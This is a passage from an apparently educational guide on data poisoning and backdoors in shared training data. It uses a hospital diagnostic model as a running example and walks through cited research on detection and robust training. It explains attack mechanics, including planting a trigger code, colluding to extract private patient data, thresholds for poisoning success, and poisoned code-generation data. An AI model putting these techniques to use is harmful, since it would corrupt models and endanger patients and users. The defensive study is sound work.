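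The group's success tends to rise in steps. Suppose the honest data include 180 patients with the same combination of symptoms, 144 labelled "ill" and 36 "healthy". If the model simply predicts the most common label, the first 108 records the group adds with those symptoms and the label "healthy" change nothing, and the 109th changes the prediction for every patient with those symptoms. Other combinations have larger or smaller gaps between the two labels, so each has its own threshold. A real model also learns from patients with similar symptoms, so its predictions would usually change more gradually.

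Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platform that collects car ratings from 1,000,000 users. A group campaigning against certain sports utility vehicles tried to plant the rating "poor". By their formula, the group would need about 10% of users to have a significant effect, but just under 5% was enough in the simulation. To stop the model from rating the same vehicles "excellent", the group used 2,000 members to estimate which rating to promote. The formula again gave about 10%, but about 3% was enough.

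The formula overestimates the group size needed because it allows for unlucky estimates. This problem shrinks as the group grows, so a group with the same share of users can guarantee itself more success on a larger platform. The finding concerns what the group can know in advance and doesn't imply that a given share of altered records does more damage in a larger training set.

These percentages are at best a rough guide for the hospital. The data were synthetic and had a limited number of possible combinations, whereas many combinations of blood test results and ages occur only once. The theory also assumes that members resemble everyone else, although Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against these cars probably own fewer of them. And a user with one record has much less influence than a contributor with 2,000 records. Just under 5% of a million users is almost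 50,000 people, while 5% of the hospital's data is half of one contributor's dataset.

### Presenting the trigger

Attackers can also split the work, with one poisoning the training data and another exploiting the trained model. Suppose a contributor plants the code X99 in the shared dataset, and an accomplice works at a clinic that refers patients to the hospital. The accomplice enters X99 for an ill patient who wants a clean result for a life-insurance application, and the model calls the patient healthy. Neither attacker needs access to both the training data and the hospital's systems.

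Colluding attackers only have to share the trigger. The contributor can pass it on before the upload or years later, and can give or sell it to several people. Investigators at the clinic might find only an odd code on a few forms, while those at the platform might find only some mislabelled patients, so someone has to connect the two findings to see the attack.

A contributor doesn't need an accomplice if the trigger is their own user name, as it could be in the security-alert experiment, or a natural attribute such as smoking.

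The accomplice can also try X99 on the finished model and report back, so that the contributor can adjust the poison before the hospital retrains. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of collusion to become more effective with each round, though they didn't test it. Their paper, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), organises earlier research and covers collusion between people who poison training data and people who attack the finished model, as well as collusion among the model's users.

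### Extracting private information

An accomplice may want to learn about the training data instead of controlling a prediction. If all the hospital's training records come from an open platform, the accomplice can extract little that they couldn't download. But if the hospital adds 5,000 confidential records of its own patients, the model's answers may reveal something about those patients, and a contributor's poisoned data can make those answers reveal more.

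A contributor who poisons the shared dataset can help an accomplice with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose the accomplice knows a man's measurements and wants to find out whether he was one of the hospital's patients. Nearly all patients like him are ill, so the model predicts a risk of about 95% whether or not it trained on his record, and querying it doesn't help the accomplice. Now suppose the contributor has uploaded two records with his exact measurements, both labelled "healthy". A model flexible enough to memorise individual records would predict a risk near 0% if those were the only records with his measurements, and near 33% if the training data also included the hospital's own record of him, labelled "ill". The accomplice can tell the two cases apart with one query.

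This example shows why memorisation matters, but it is idealised. A logistic regression with a few dozen weights couldn't treat one patient so differently from similar ones, and a well-regularised neural network might not either.

Duddu and colleagues identify three factors that a poisoner can increase and that an attacker on the finished model can exploit:

- The length of the data's tail, meaning how many rare kinds of record it contains. Models tend to memorise rare records.
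- The difference in the model's behaviour between records it trained on and other records, or between models trained on different datasets.
- The difference in its behaviour between groups, such as men and women.

They use these factors to predict collusion. If poisoning increases a factor in a way that makes another attack more effective, the two attackers can benefit from colluding. In the example of the ill man, the contributor increases the difference between the model's behaviour with and without the man's record, and membership inference depends on that difference.

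Duddu and colleagues surveyed 28 papers on collusion between poisoners and attackers on finished models. Besides membership inference, the papers cover attacks that guess a hidden attribute of a record, estimate the make-up of the training data (such as its share of women) or reconstruct whole records. They also cover inputs altered to fool the model, and models that treat some groups worse than others. According to the survey, poisoning helped in every category.

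Some of that evidence doesn't apply to attackers who only share datasets. Among the papers on reconstruction, *Privacy Backdoors* assumes the attacker can corrupt a pretrained model, and another assumes the attacker can tamper with the model's architecture. Someone who contributes records can do neither unless the recipient also accepts a model or code from them. The evidence on poisoning by adding records, as in the example above, applies much more directly.

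### The five tested cases

Duddu and colleagues tested five combinations of attacks that they hadn't found in earlier work. The only one involving poisoning tested whether a backdoor would help a second attacker steal the model by sending it many images and training a copy on its outputs. They predicted from their factors that it wouldn't, because a backdoor lengthens the tail of the data distribution, adding rare cases that the copy will fail to learn.

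They trained the target on 25,000 images from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The backdoor's trigger was a white patch. The table shows results for attackers who sent 25,000 queries. Agreement is the share of clean test images on which the copy and the target gave the same answer.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
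|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.4% | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 62.2% | 56.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 37.5% |

Poisoning made the copies less accurate and less faithful, as predicted. But it also made the targets much worse, and the copies of poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the models they copied. The copies' lower accuracy is therefore no evidence that stealing became harder. Their lower agreement with the targets is better evidence, though it may be due to the general damage to the targets rather than to a longer tail.

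That damage is surprising because backdoors usually reduce clean accuracy only slightly, and this one reduced it by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100 at the lowest poisoning rate. The paper gives the poisoning rates as 0.05% to 0.2% in its setup but 5% to 20% in its results. The higher figures seem more plausible given the damage. A backdoor that left clean accuracy intact might affect model stealing differently.

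In the other four cases, both attackers use the finished model and neither is a contributor. In one, an attacker who had stolen a copy of the model helped another infer the make-up of the training data. The task was to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the people in a set of celebrity photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker's accuracy rose from 70% without the copy to 99% with a copy of the same architecture. A hospital that lets anyone query its model could face such cooperation even if none of the datasets it downloaded were poisoned.

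In the remaining three cases, one attacker reconstructed training records and passed them to another. The records improved the second attacker's guesses about hidden attributes and the make-up of the data. They also improved membership inference, although the gain shrank when reconstructed records made up three quarters of the second attacker's data. These three results are less relevant to the hospital because the reconstruction method assumed access to gradients, which the hospital never sends out.

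Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a summary by the same research group, says the method accurately predicts new cases of collusion. For collusion between a contributor and a user of the model, that claim rests on one new experiment, where the method predicted that collusion wouldn't help. The paper describes the method more cautiously, as a heuristic based on correlations, with no theoretical guarantee.

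Who can query the model matters for all of these attacks. If only hospital staff can use it, an accomplice needs a job there to extract private records, and extraction is harder if staff see only a diagnosis without probabilities. Presenting a trigger is easier because patients and referring clinics supply the inputs. An accomplice with no access to the model can enter X99 on a referral form and rely on someone at the hospital to run the model.

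## Finding poisoned records and testing the trained model

The hospital can read every record before training and can train as many trial models as it has time for. It should first run the checks that need only simple statistics or a small model, because they take the least compute.

### Checks before training

Searching 20,000 records for duplicates takes seconds. It would expose an attacker who padded several accounts with copied patient records, and it would find the two false records in the membership-inference example, which copy a real patient's measurements. An attacker can defeat exact matching by changing one digit, so the hospital should also look for records that match in all but one or two fields. Duplicates don't prove an attack, since a patient may have visited two clinics.

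To check labels, the hospital can train a simple model on nine of the ten datasets, predict the labels in the tenth, and repeat this for each dataset. Suppose the predictions differ from 10% of honest labels. An insider's dataset of 2,000 records includes 100 ill patients with the code X99 and the label "healthy", and the model classifies 90 of them as ill. The predictions then differ from 280 of the insider's labels (90 poisoned and 190 honest), or 14%. Chance alone would rarely push an honest dataset above 12%, although a clinic's unusual patients might.

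A contributor who adds a trigger only to correctly labelled records would pass this check. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a variant of the check for certain clean-label attacks, which alter an input until a neural network represents it similarly to records of another class. The variant compares each record's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation, where an altered record's label doesn't match those of its neighbours.

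Outlier removal deletes records that lie far from the rest. It works much better if the hospital uses its reference set to define the normal range. In the earlier blood-test example, honest readings averaged 100 and an insider supplied a tenth of the records, all with a reading of 200. Suppose the honest readings have a standard deviation of 10. The insider's records raise the merged average to 110 and the standard deviation to about 31, so a reading of 200 falls within the common cutoff of three standard deviations from the average. The same reading is ten standard deviations from the reference set's average.

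*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the same weakness in earlier work. Without trusted data, an established outlier filter became much less effective, and attackers who supplied at least 30% of the data could mount stronger attacks. Even a well-fitted filter misses ordinary patients with false labels, because their measurements are not extreme.

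The hospital can also compare each dataset as a whole with the reference set. In the example with five colluding attackers, 28% of the patients in each poisoned dataset smoked, compared with 20% elsewhere. Chance alone can produce a gap of up to about four percentage points between samples of 2,000 and 500 records, so a gap of eight points stands out. But if the hospital compares 50 measurements in each of ten datasets, about 25 of the 500 comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level even if nobody has cheated. A cutoff strict enough to prevent most of these false alarms would only just detect the difference in smoking rates.

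A lone attacker's code X99 is easier to find this way, because it appears in 5% of one dataset and in none of the reference records. A code that only one honest clinic uses might show the same pattern, so someone would have to call the clinic to check whether the code is legitimate.

Finally, the hospital can measure how each dataset affects the model's accuracy. It trains one model on all ten datasets and ten more with a different dataset missing each time. Suppose the full model and the model without dataset 4 give different answers for 20 of the 500 reference patients, and the model without dataset 4 is right about 15 of them, making it two percentage points more accurate. A split at least this uneven happens by chance about 4% of the time, but with ten datasets to test, the hospital has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing such a split for at least one of them.

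Published versions of this test assess individual records. Chen and colleagues note that they require retraining the model on the order of once per record, which rules them out for deep networks. The hospital tests whole datasets, so it needs only eleven models. The method suits attacks in which one contributor tries to reduce the model's accuracy. If five contributors collude and spread the poison evenly across their datasets, removing one dataset leaves four fifths of the poison in place, and accuracy may barely change.

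Testing on reference records cannot detect a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Training error doesn't reveal a backdoor either, because a backdoored model also fits the poisoned records well, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* points out.

### Most flagged records are honest

Suppose the hospital finds a filter that catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones. If 1% of its 20,000 records are poisoned, the results are:

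| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 180 | 20 |
| Honest records | 990 | 18,810 |

The filter flags 1,170 records, and only 15% of them are poisoned. The dataset has 99 honest records for every poisoned one, so even a small error rate on honest records produces more false alarms than correct ones. At two minutes per record, a doctor would need 39 hours to review all the flagged records.

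Deleting everything flagged would remove 5% of the hospital's honest data, which it can probably do without. The loss would do more harm if most of the false alarms came from one group, such as patients over eighty.

The hospital could run a second filter with the same error rates and delete only the records that both flag. If the filters made mistakes independently, the hospital would delete 162 poisoned records and about 50 honest ones, but 38 poisoned records would now get through. In practice, two filters that look for unusual records will tend to make the same mistakes.

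Whether 20 missed records matter depends on the attack. The poisoned agents in the earlier experiments needed about 100 traces before they misbehaved reliably, but one optimised image trigger worked with 25 images. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single record can be enough. The attacker needs to know the number of training records, a limit on how far those records spread, and a bound on certain residuals, but doesn't need to see the records themselves. The proof doesn't cover whether a filter would notice the poisoned record, and the paper describes undetectable poison as an open problem.

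### Spectral signatures

Filters that examine raw inputs work poorly on images, because clean images vary so much that a small trigger patch barely stands out. The trigger is easier to detect inside a neural network that has learned the backdoor. Each layer of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, and the list from a late layer, called the representation, reflects what the network uses to choose a label. Training tends to amplify the trigger in the representation because the trigger predicts the attacker's label.

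Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter with five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representation R(x) of every record x with that label, and subtract their average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each record by ((R(x) − R̄)·v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction, and delete the highest scorers.
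5. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The recipient has to state in advance the largest number of poisoned records they expect, and the filter deletes 1.5 times that number for each label. It will leave poisoned records in the dataset if the estimate is too low and delete clean records unnecessarily if it is too high.

The method rests on the assumption that poisoned and honest records with the same label have clearly different average representations. Let ε be the poisoned share of the records with one label, and let σ² be a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups if

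(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. An insider's 100 records with the code X99 make up about 0.6% of the hospital's around 16,000 patients labelled "healthy", so the averages must be about 31σ apart. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows that rare poison is harder to find because it has less effect on which direction varies most.

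Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 relabelled images with a trigger to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The backdoors in their main results worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the highest rate was 8.3%, and in that case a network trained without poison gave the attacker's label 8.0% of the time. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The least complete clean-up left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the data, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. A filter doesn't have to find every poisoned record if the ones it misses are too few for the network to learn the backdoor.

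This setting matches the hospital's, because the attacker supplies data and the user does the training, but the poisoned share of the class was much higher. Other attacks defeat the filter. In a test from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of 800 images were poisoned, and the filter was allowed to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. The filter assumes that poisoned and honest images have different representations, and in this test they were much alike.

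A trigger's size is a poor guide to whether spectral signatures will work. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where representations don't separate well. But when Alex and colleagues tested the method against single backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut a one-pixel trigger's success rate from 67% to 1%, while a four-pixel patch still succeeded 89% of the time.

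### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also starts by training a network on the suspect data. Chen and colleagues take each record's activations in the last hidden layer, group the records by label, and compress each list of activations to ten numbers. They then use a standard algorithm to split each group into two clusters. Clean and poisoned records should have different activations because the network classifies clean records by their resemblance to the class and poisoned ones by the trigger.

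The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the recipient has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for one cluster that is much smaller than the other, or for two that are unusually well separated. The most reliable test in their experiments was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed records. If the hospital did this with a cluster of X99 patients, the new model would classify most of them as ill, although they are labelled "healthy". For correctly labelled patients, the model's predictions would mostly match the existing labels.

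The method distinguished poisoned images from clean ones with almost 100% accuracy when poison made up 10% of each class of handwritten digits. Clustering the raw pixels was only 59% accurate. The method also worked on traffic signs and film reviews, and on a class that combined the digits 7, 8 and 9, where the algorithm might have separated the digits from each other instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones.

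The hospital's X99 records are a far smaller share of their class than any of these. With so little poison, the algorithm might well divide healthy patients by age or sex and leave the X99 records scattered between the clusters. The relabelling test can also miss poisoned records if a clinic adds a trigger to the records of correctly labelled ill patients. A model trained without those records will still classify most of them as ill, so the test will clear the cluster.

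*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that cluster-separation scores for clean image sets overlapped with, and sometimes exceeded, those for sets that included triggered images. But the triggers exploited weaknesses in models that nobody had poisoned, so the networks had never learned the kind of rule that activation clustering is meant to detect.

### Can detection be guaranteed?

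*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently effective trigger attack must leave a detectable difference between clean and poisoned data. The paper's test needs a dataset known to be clean, a suspect dataset, and a model trained on each.

For a given patient, the test computes a p-value for each label under each model. The p-value is the share of known records that fit their own labels no better than the patient fits the label being tested. A p-value near zero means that almost every known record fits better, so the label is implausible. The test flags the patient if no single label is plausible under both models.

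Take an ill patient with the code X99 and a cutoff of 0.05. The numbers here are invented.

| Label | p-value, clean model | p-value, suspect model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Healthy | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Neither label reaches 0.05 in the last column, so the test flags the patient. Without the code, "ill" would be plausible under both models, and the test would not flag the patient.

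If the datasets are independent and the order of records in each carries no information, the test flags a patient with probability at most 1 − (1 − c)², where c is the cutoff, or 9.75% for a cutoff of 0.05. The test always flags inputs on which an attack is effective.

That second part depends on a narrow definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean model and is the only plausible label under the poisoned one. No label is then plausible under both models, which is the condition the test checks. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that change some predictions without making the model that confident. The theory also covers only classification, and the formal definition includes attacks that alter records but not attacks that add new ones.

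The test did well in experiments on images. When 1% of CIFAR-10 training images carried a patch, it missed at most 1.4% of triggered test images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, it missed only about 6% of triggered images. However, the researchers chose new images to poison on every pass through the data, whereas a contributor's poisoned records stay the same throughout training. A rate of 0.01% meant five poisoned images per pass but up to 1,000 different ones over 200 passes, so the rate understates how many different poisoned images the model saw.

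These results also concern inputs to the finished model, since the test flagged held-out images and wasn't used to find poisoned records in the training set. The hospital could use the test to screen incoming patients, but would need a clean model for comparison. It could train one on its 500 reference records, though a model trained on so few might leave both labels plausible for many patients, which could cause the test to miss attacks. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the method needs.

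*RPP* (2026) offers a different guarantee, for detecting individual triggered samples. It holds only if the trigger is large enough and a small disturbance to a triggered input lowers the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label. Experiments support the second condition, but the hospital can't confirm either condition for a trigger it hasn't found.

### Following the loss during training

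Alex and colleagues developed BaDLoss to defend against several simultaneous backdoors. It tracks how quickly the model learns each record. Measurements of seven backdoors showed that some were easier to learn than honest records and others were harder. BaDLoss therefore looks for records learned at any unusual pace, whereas earlier methods assumed that poisoned records were always easier to learn or always harder.

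In BaDLoss, the defender adds 250 trusted examples to the training data, trains a model for 30 passes, and records the loss on every example after each pass. The defender then measures how far each example's loss curve is from the 50 most similar trusted curves, deletes the 40% of examples with the greatest distances, and trains a new model on the rest.

The researchers tested it on the simultaneous backdoors described earlier, seven in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB. They compared it with six other defences, including the two described above and Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers. The other three were frequency analysis, which looks for unnatural fine patterns in an image; anti-backdoor learning, which removes examples that the model learns unusually fast; and cognitive distillation, which removes images in which a very small part determines the network's response.

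| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 average attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 81% | 97% | 89% |
| Neural Cleanse | 92% | 81% | 97% | 89% |
| Activation clustering | 92% | 83% | 98% | 89% |
| Spectral signatures | 91% | 46% | 97% | 81% |
| Frequency analysis | 10% | 29% | 97% | 74% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 91% | 64% | 97% | 86% |
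| Cognitive distillation | 91% | 67% | 97% | 82% |
| BaDLoss | 88% | 8% | 95% | 10% |

Alex and colleagues report averages of 64% and 84% for existing defences, but these include the model with no defence. Without it, the six defences average about 62% and 83%, which makes little difference to the comparison.

BaDLoss did much better than any other defence that left a usable model, but two backdoors partly survived. A wave-like pattern on correctly labelled images still worked 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies worked 49% of the time on GTSRB. The comparison favours BaDLoss somewhat, because it deleted 40% of the data while spectral signatures and two other defences deleted 15%.

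The newer method's advantage was less consistent when the data contained only one backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 4%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. On GTSRB, the attack success rate was 33%, compared with 10% for Neural Cleanse. A recipient who knew there was only one small trigger would have done better with Neural Cleanse, but recipients can't know that.

If 1% of the hospital's 20,000 records are poisoned, deleting 8,000 records would also remove at least 7,800 honest ones. Alex and colleagues warn that the deletions may harm rare classes most, because the model's loss on them is less steady. The same could happen to patients over eighty, whom an attacker might already have wanted to harm. An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could also design poison that the model learns at a normal pace.

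The hospital has enough checked records to supply the 250 trusted examples. But those records would become training data, so it couldn't use them to test the model afterwards.

### Poison without a trigger

In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested the older filters against an attack that has no trigger for them to detect. The training set contained 1,200 short programming tasks, each paired with Python code that solves it. The attacker replaced some of the safe code with code that does the same job but contains a security flaw, and left the task descriptions unchanged. The victim then fine-tuned one of three fairly small language models for code on this data, much as a recipient of a shared dataset would.

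Spectral signatures and activation clustering both failed. The study measured them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned records that the filter flags). A perfect filter scores 1. Even when 20% of the records were poisoned, the best scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. On entirely clean data, one version of activation clustering wrongly flagged 61% of records.

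The backdoors in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) do use triggers, and they worked every time when 1% of the data was poisoned. Going by the formula above, poison at that rate would be hard to find even with a trigger. A filter that fails at 20% offers no protection against it.

A static analyser did better. It reads code without running it and looks for patterns known to be unsafe, so it doesn't need a trained model, and its results don't depend on how unusual the poisoned records are.

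| Poisoned records | Found | Missed | Safe records flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 | 0.57 |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 | 0.70 |

The analyser found about 60% of the poisoned records at every poisoning rate tested. Its precision rose from 30% to 80% as the rate increased, largely because there was more poison to find. If the analyser had the same error rates as in the 5% test, then in a dataset of 20,000 records with 1% poison it would find about 117 of the 200 poisoned records and wrongly flag nearly 1,400 clean ones.

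Improta measured detection and the general quality of the generated code, but did not test how often the models wrote flawed code or whether deleting 60% of the poison would have prevented it. The dataset was also small. Still, the analyser's lead suggests that a recipient should use expert knowledge of what a bad record looks like wherever it exists. For the hospital, that would be a list of medically implausible combinations, such as a healthy label beside a test result that nearly always means disease.

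Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found poisoned fine-tuning data that none of the 11 dataset-level defences they tested reliably neutralised.

### Testing the trained model

Some poison will get past the filters, so the hospital should also test the finished model. A random reference set has too few patients from small groups to test those groups well, but the hospital can test them better with the same effort by choosing whom to include. It might pick ten medically important groups and have its doctors check 50 patients from each.

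Suppose the model is normally wrong for 10% of patients in each group, and poisoning would raise that to 30% in one group. If the hospital investigates any group with at least ten errors among its 50 sampled patients, it has a 96% chance of catching the attack. But each unaffected group has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one across ten such groups is about 22%. Raising the cutoff to 12 errors reduces that chance to about 3% and still catches the attack 86% of the time. To estimate overall accuracy from this sample, the hospital has to weight each group's accuracy by the group's real share of patients.

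This helps only with groups that the hospital thinks to test, and it won't reveal a backdoor.

To look for a backdoor, the hospital can edit its reference records and see how the model's predictions change. This is easy with tabular data. If the training data contain 1,000 different codes and categories, the hospital can insert each one into all 500 reference records and compare the 500,000 new predictions with the old ones, which takes seconds for a small model. Most values will change few predictions, but X99 will switch the prediction for nearly every ill patient to healthy. If the model is a logistic regression, the hospital can read its weights and see that the one for X99 is enormous.

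Searching for a trigger made of two values would require about 250 million predictions, which is slow but possible. Triggers that combine several fields or depend on exact measurements produce too many possibilities to try. A natural trigger such as smoking is hard to recognise because the model should respond to smoking to some extent anyway.

There are too many possible image patches to try them all, so Neural Cleanse uses optimisation to find, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model give that label to clean images in general. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. In tests by Alex and colleagues, the method reduced average attack success on GTSRB from 74% to 10% with one backdoor at a time, but as the table above shows, it had no effect against several at once.

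Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who teaches a trigger only through the labels of poisoned records cannot make it impossible for others to reconstruct. Such a trigger therefore lacks the protection of a digital signature, which only the owner of the secret key can produce. The model has to learn the trigger's rule from the poisoned records during training, so a defender who can inspect the model and has as many correctly identified examples of triggered inputs could learn the rule too. In experiments on language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

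The result is encouraging for the hospital, which has the model's weights and every poisoned record. But the theorem assumes that the defender knows which records are poisoned, and the hospital doesn't. If one of the filters caught some of the poisoned records, the hospital could use them to work out the trigger and then search for other records that contain it.

### Weakening a backdoor

If the hospital finds poisoned records, the safest repair is to delete them and train again from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster repair that corrects the labels of the poisoned records and continues training the model on them. On handwritten digits, this took 14 passes over the corrected records, compared with 80 passes over the full data for a new model. Error on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from over 30% to at most 1.6% in every class. The method requires the right label for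 each poisoned record. In this test, a third of the training data was poisoned, so there were plenty of examples to correct.

A recipient who suspects a backdoor but can't find the records that caused it can prune the network, which means removing some of its neurons. A method described by Chen and colleagues removes neurons that stay inactive on trusted data until accuracy on those data has fallen by a chosen amount, then fine-tunes the remaining network. It depends on the backdoor using neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. The model loses some accuracy, and a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary predictions may remain.

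Fine-tuning on clean data alone does not reliably remove backdoors. In the experiments described earlier, some backdoors survived 5,000 clean examples, and the one that almost disappeared required 100,000. The hospital has only 500 reference records, and if it trained on them, it would have no independent data left to test the result.

For the hospital, then, pruning and fine-tuning are poor substitutes for retraining without the suspect datasets, which takes little compute for a model as small as the hospital's. Pruning and fine-tuning matter more to a recipient whose backdoor came with someone else's pretrained model, because that recipient must either try to weaken the backdoor or start again from a different model.

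## Training methods that limit what each contributor can change

The hospital can protect its model without finding any poisoned records if it uses the contributors' identities during training. In the earlier example of patients with rare symptoms, no training procedure could distinguish false labels from true ones using the merged data. If the hospital keeps the datasets separate, it can see that nine contributors each have about 222 of these patients, all with the same label, while the tenth has 2,000 with the opposite label. If most contributors are honest, the label used by the nine is correct.

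### Keeping the datasets that agree

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves how much this information helps. Suppose m contributors supply n records each, and k of the contributors are malicious, a share of α = k/m. The attackers can see all the datasets, know the training method and work together.

If the hospital merges everything and then trains, even with a method designed to resist bad records, there are cases where a perfect rule exists but the model has more than a 5% chance of an error rate above

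α / (8(1 − α)).

With one malicious contributor in ten, this is about 1.4%, and it doesn't shrink when each contributor supplies more records. The proof uses a rare kind of patient with contradictory labels, much like the example above.

A method that keeps the datasets apart can do better as long as fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. It measures the distance between two datasets, called the discrepancy, as

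d(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = max over h of |error of h on Dᵢ − error of h on Dⱼ|,

where h can be any rule that the model could learn. In the rare-symptoms example, a rule that is always right has an error rate of 0% on each honest dataset and 100% on the malicious one, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

The method then has three steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of datasets.
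2. Keep each dataset that is within a set threshold of at least half of the others.
3. Merge the datasets that remain and train as usual.

Honest datasets pass because they are samples from the same population, so any rule has a similar error rate on all of them. A malicious dataset can pass only if it is close to at least one honest dataset. It then can't change any rule's measured error by much, so it can't mislead the training much.

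Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the model's error exceeds that of the best available rule by at most

2 s((m − k)n) + 6α s(n).

Here s(n) is a limit on how far any rule's error on n honest records can be from its true error. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so both terms halve if every contributor supplies four times as many records. The first term is the usual cost of learning from a limited number of honest records, and the second is the cost of the attack. To keep the extra error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the method needs at most on the order of

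(log(m/δ) / ε²) · (1/√((1 − α)m) + α)²

records from each contributor.

These guarantees are weak for a project as small as the hospital's. With ten contributors, 2,000 records each and one attacker, the bound for a two-class model allows 9.3 percentage points of extra error at 95% confidence, even without the terms that depend on the model's complexity. The same calculation gives 12.1 points for a single trusted dataset of 2,000 records, so using the shared data still improves the guarantee. With two attackers, the bound rises to 14.5 points, which is worse than for the trusted dataset alone. The actual error could be far lower in all three cases.

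The threshold is also loose. It is at least 16 points in the same calculation, but an insider who falsifies 100 of 2,000 records can change a rule's error on that dataset by at most five points, so the dataset would almost certainly pass. Accepting it does little harm to average accuracy, but 100 records with the code X99 could still plant a backdoor. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it limits errors on ordinary patients, none of whom have the code.

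Konstantinov and colleagues also prove lower bounds that apply to every method. For some populations where a perfect rule exists, the model has more than a 5% chance of an error rate above α/(8n), where α is the share of contributors who are malicious and n is the number of examples in each dataset. This holds however many contributors take part. If a disease is so rare that only one honest dataset includes a case, a single attacker can supply a case with the opposite label, and the hospital then has one dataset supporting each label. If the share of malicious contributors stays the same, adding contributors doesn't solve this unless each dataset also grows. If the number of attackers stays fixed as honest contributors join, α falls and the problem shrinks.

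When no perfect rule exists, a second lower bound applies: the extra error can exceed √(d/(1280mn)) + α/(16n) with probability above 1/64, where d is the model's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and must be at least 2. For the hospital, the attack adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to either lower bound. This leaves a very large gap between the damage proven unavoidable and the damage the method provably prevents.

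The upper bound requires all honest datasets to come from the same population. A specialist clinic that contributes data only on ill patients breaks this assumption. If 20% of patients elsewhere are ill, a rule that calls everyone ill is always right on the clinic's data but wrong on 80% of patients elsewhere. The distance is therefore at least 0.8, and the method discards the honest clinic's data. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a proof by Qiao that when honest contributors have different kinds of patients, no method can robustly learn one model for all of them, even if the same rule gives the correct label everywhere.

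Computing the distances is also difficult because it requires searching through every rule the model could learn, and the theorem doesn't account for this computation. For a logistic regression, the hospital could approximate the distances by training one extra classifier for each pair of datasets, or 45 small training runs for ten datasets. Large neural networks would require much more computation.

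*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) describes the 2020 algorithm as mostly of theoretical interest, because it can reject a dataset only when the datasets are impractically large. Its own method ranks the datasets instead of using a fixed threshold. If the hospital set the method's main parameter to one half, it would keep the half of the datasets with the lowest median distance from the others. This could remove an attacker's dataset without a large sample, but if only one contributor were malicious, it would also discard at least four honest datasets.

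FLEA's distance has two other parts. One compares the share of each dataset that belongs to a protected group, and the other measures how much the datasets can differ in how fairly the same rule appears to treat that group. These parts could reveal an attack on a group too small to affect overall accuracy much, if the hospital knows which group to protect. As in the earlier theorem, more than half of the datasets must be honest, and real differences between honest contributors make the comparison less reliable.

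### Weighting datasets by their distance from a reference set

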